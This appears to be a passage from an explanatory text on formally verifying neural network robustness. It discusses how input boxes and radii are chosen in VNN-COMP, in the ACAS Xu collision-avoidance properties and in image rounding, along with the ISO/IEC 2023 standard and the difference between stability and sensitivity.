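In research, the radius usually comes from convention. Ladner and colleagues explain that every image problem in VNN-COMP includes a radius, and that the time limits for a set of problems cannot total more than six hours. This gives designers a reason to choose radii that verifiers can handle. Other researchers then reuse the same values, as Afzal and colleagues did. Bosman and colleagues point out that the usual approach requires an expert to specify an acceptable radius in advance, even though the knowledge needed to do so may not be available.

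A box can be easier to justify when the inputs are physical quantities. The five-input aircraft networks in the competition come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Their inputs are the distance to another aircraft, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. Katz and colleagues wrote safety rules for these networks in their 2017 paper on Reluplex. Under one rule, the network must not advise that there is no conflict when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching fast.

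The rule's box covers every combination of distance, angle and speed within the stated limits, rather than a small region around one recorded flight. An aviation expert can judge whether the required answer is right for all of these combinations without knowing anything about the network. Treating the inputs as independent is also reasonable, since an aircraft at any of these distances could be flying at any of these speeds, but someone still has to choose the limits.

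An image box sometimes also has a physical basis. Storing brightness as one of 256 levels changes each value by at most 0.5/255, so a box of that radius covers every possible rounding error. A radius of 8/255 has no such basis unless the developer knows of a noise source or an attacker with that limit.

ISO/IEC's 2023 standard gives a method for selecting, applying and managing formal proofs of robustness. Its part on robustness assessment introduces the concept of a domain, then covers the properties of stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. A standard for neural networks in general cannot set a radius that suits every application, so the developer has to justify the domain for each system.

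Stability and sensitivity need separate checks. The four-pixel classifier is stable throughout its large fitted box, but it is not sensitive enough, because its answer stays the same when the vertical stroke becomes a horizontal one along the bottom row. A developer could specify a second set containing horizontal strokes and require the answer "horizontal" throughout it. The classifier would fail that test on a picture with a stroke along the bottom row.
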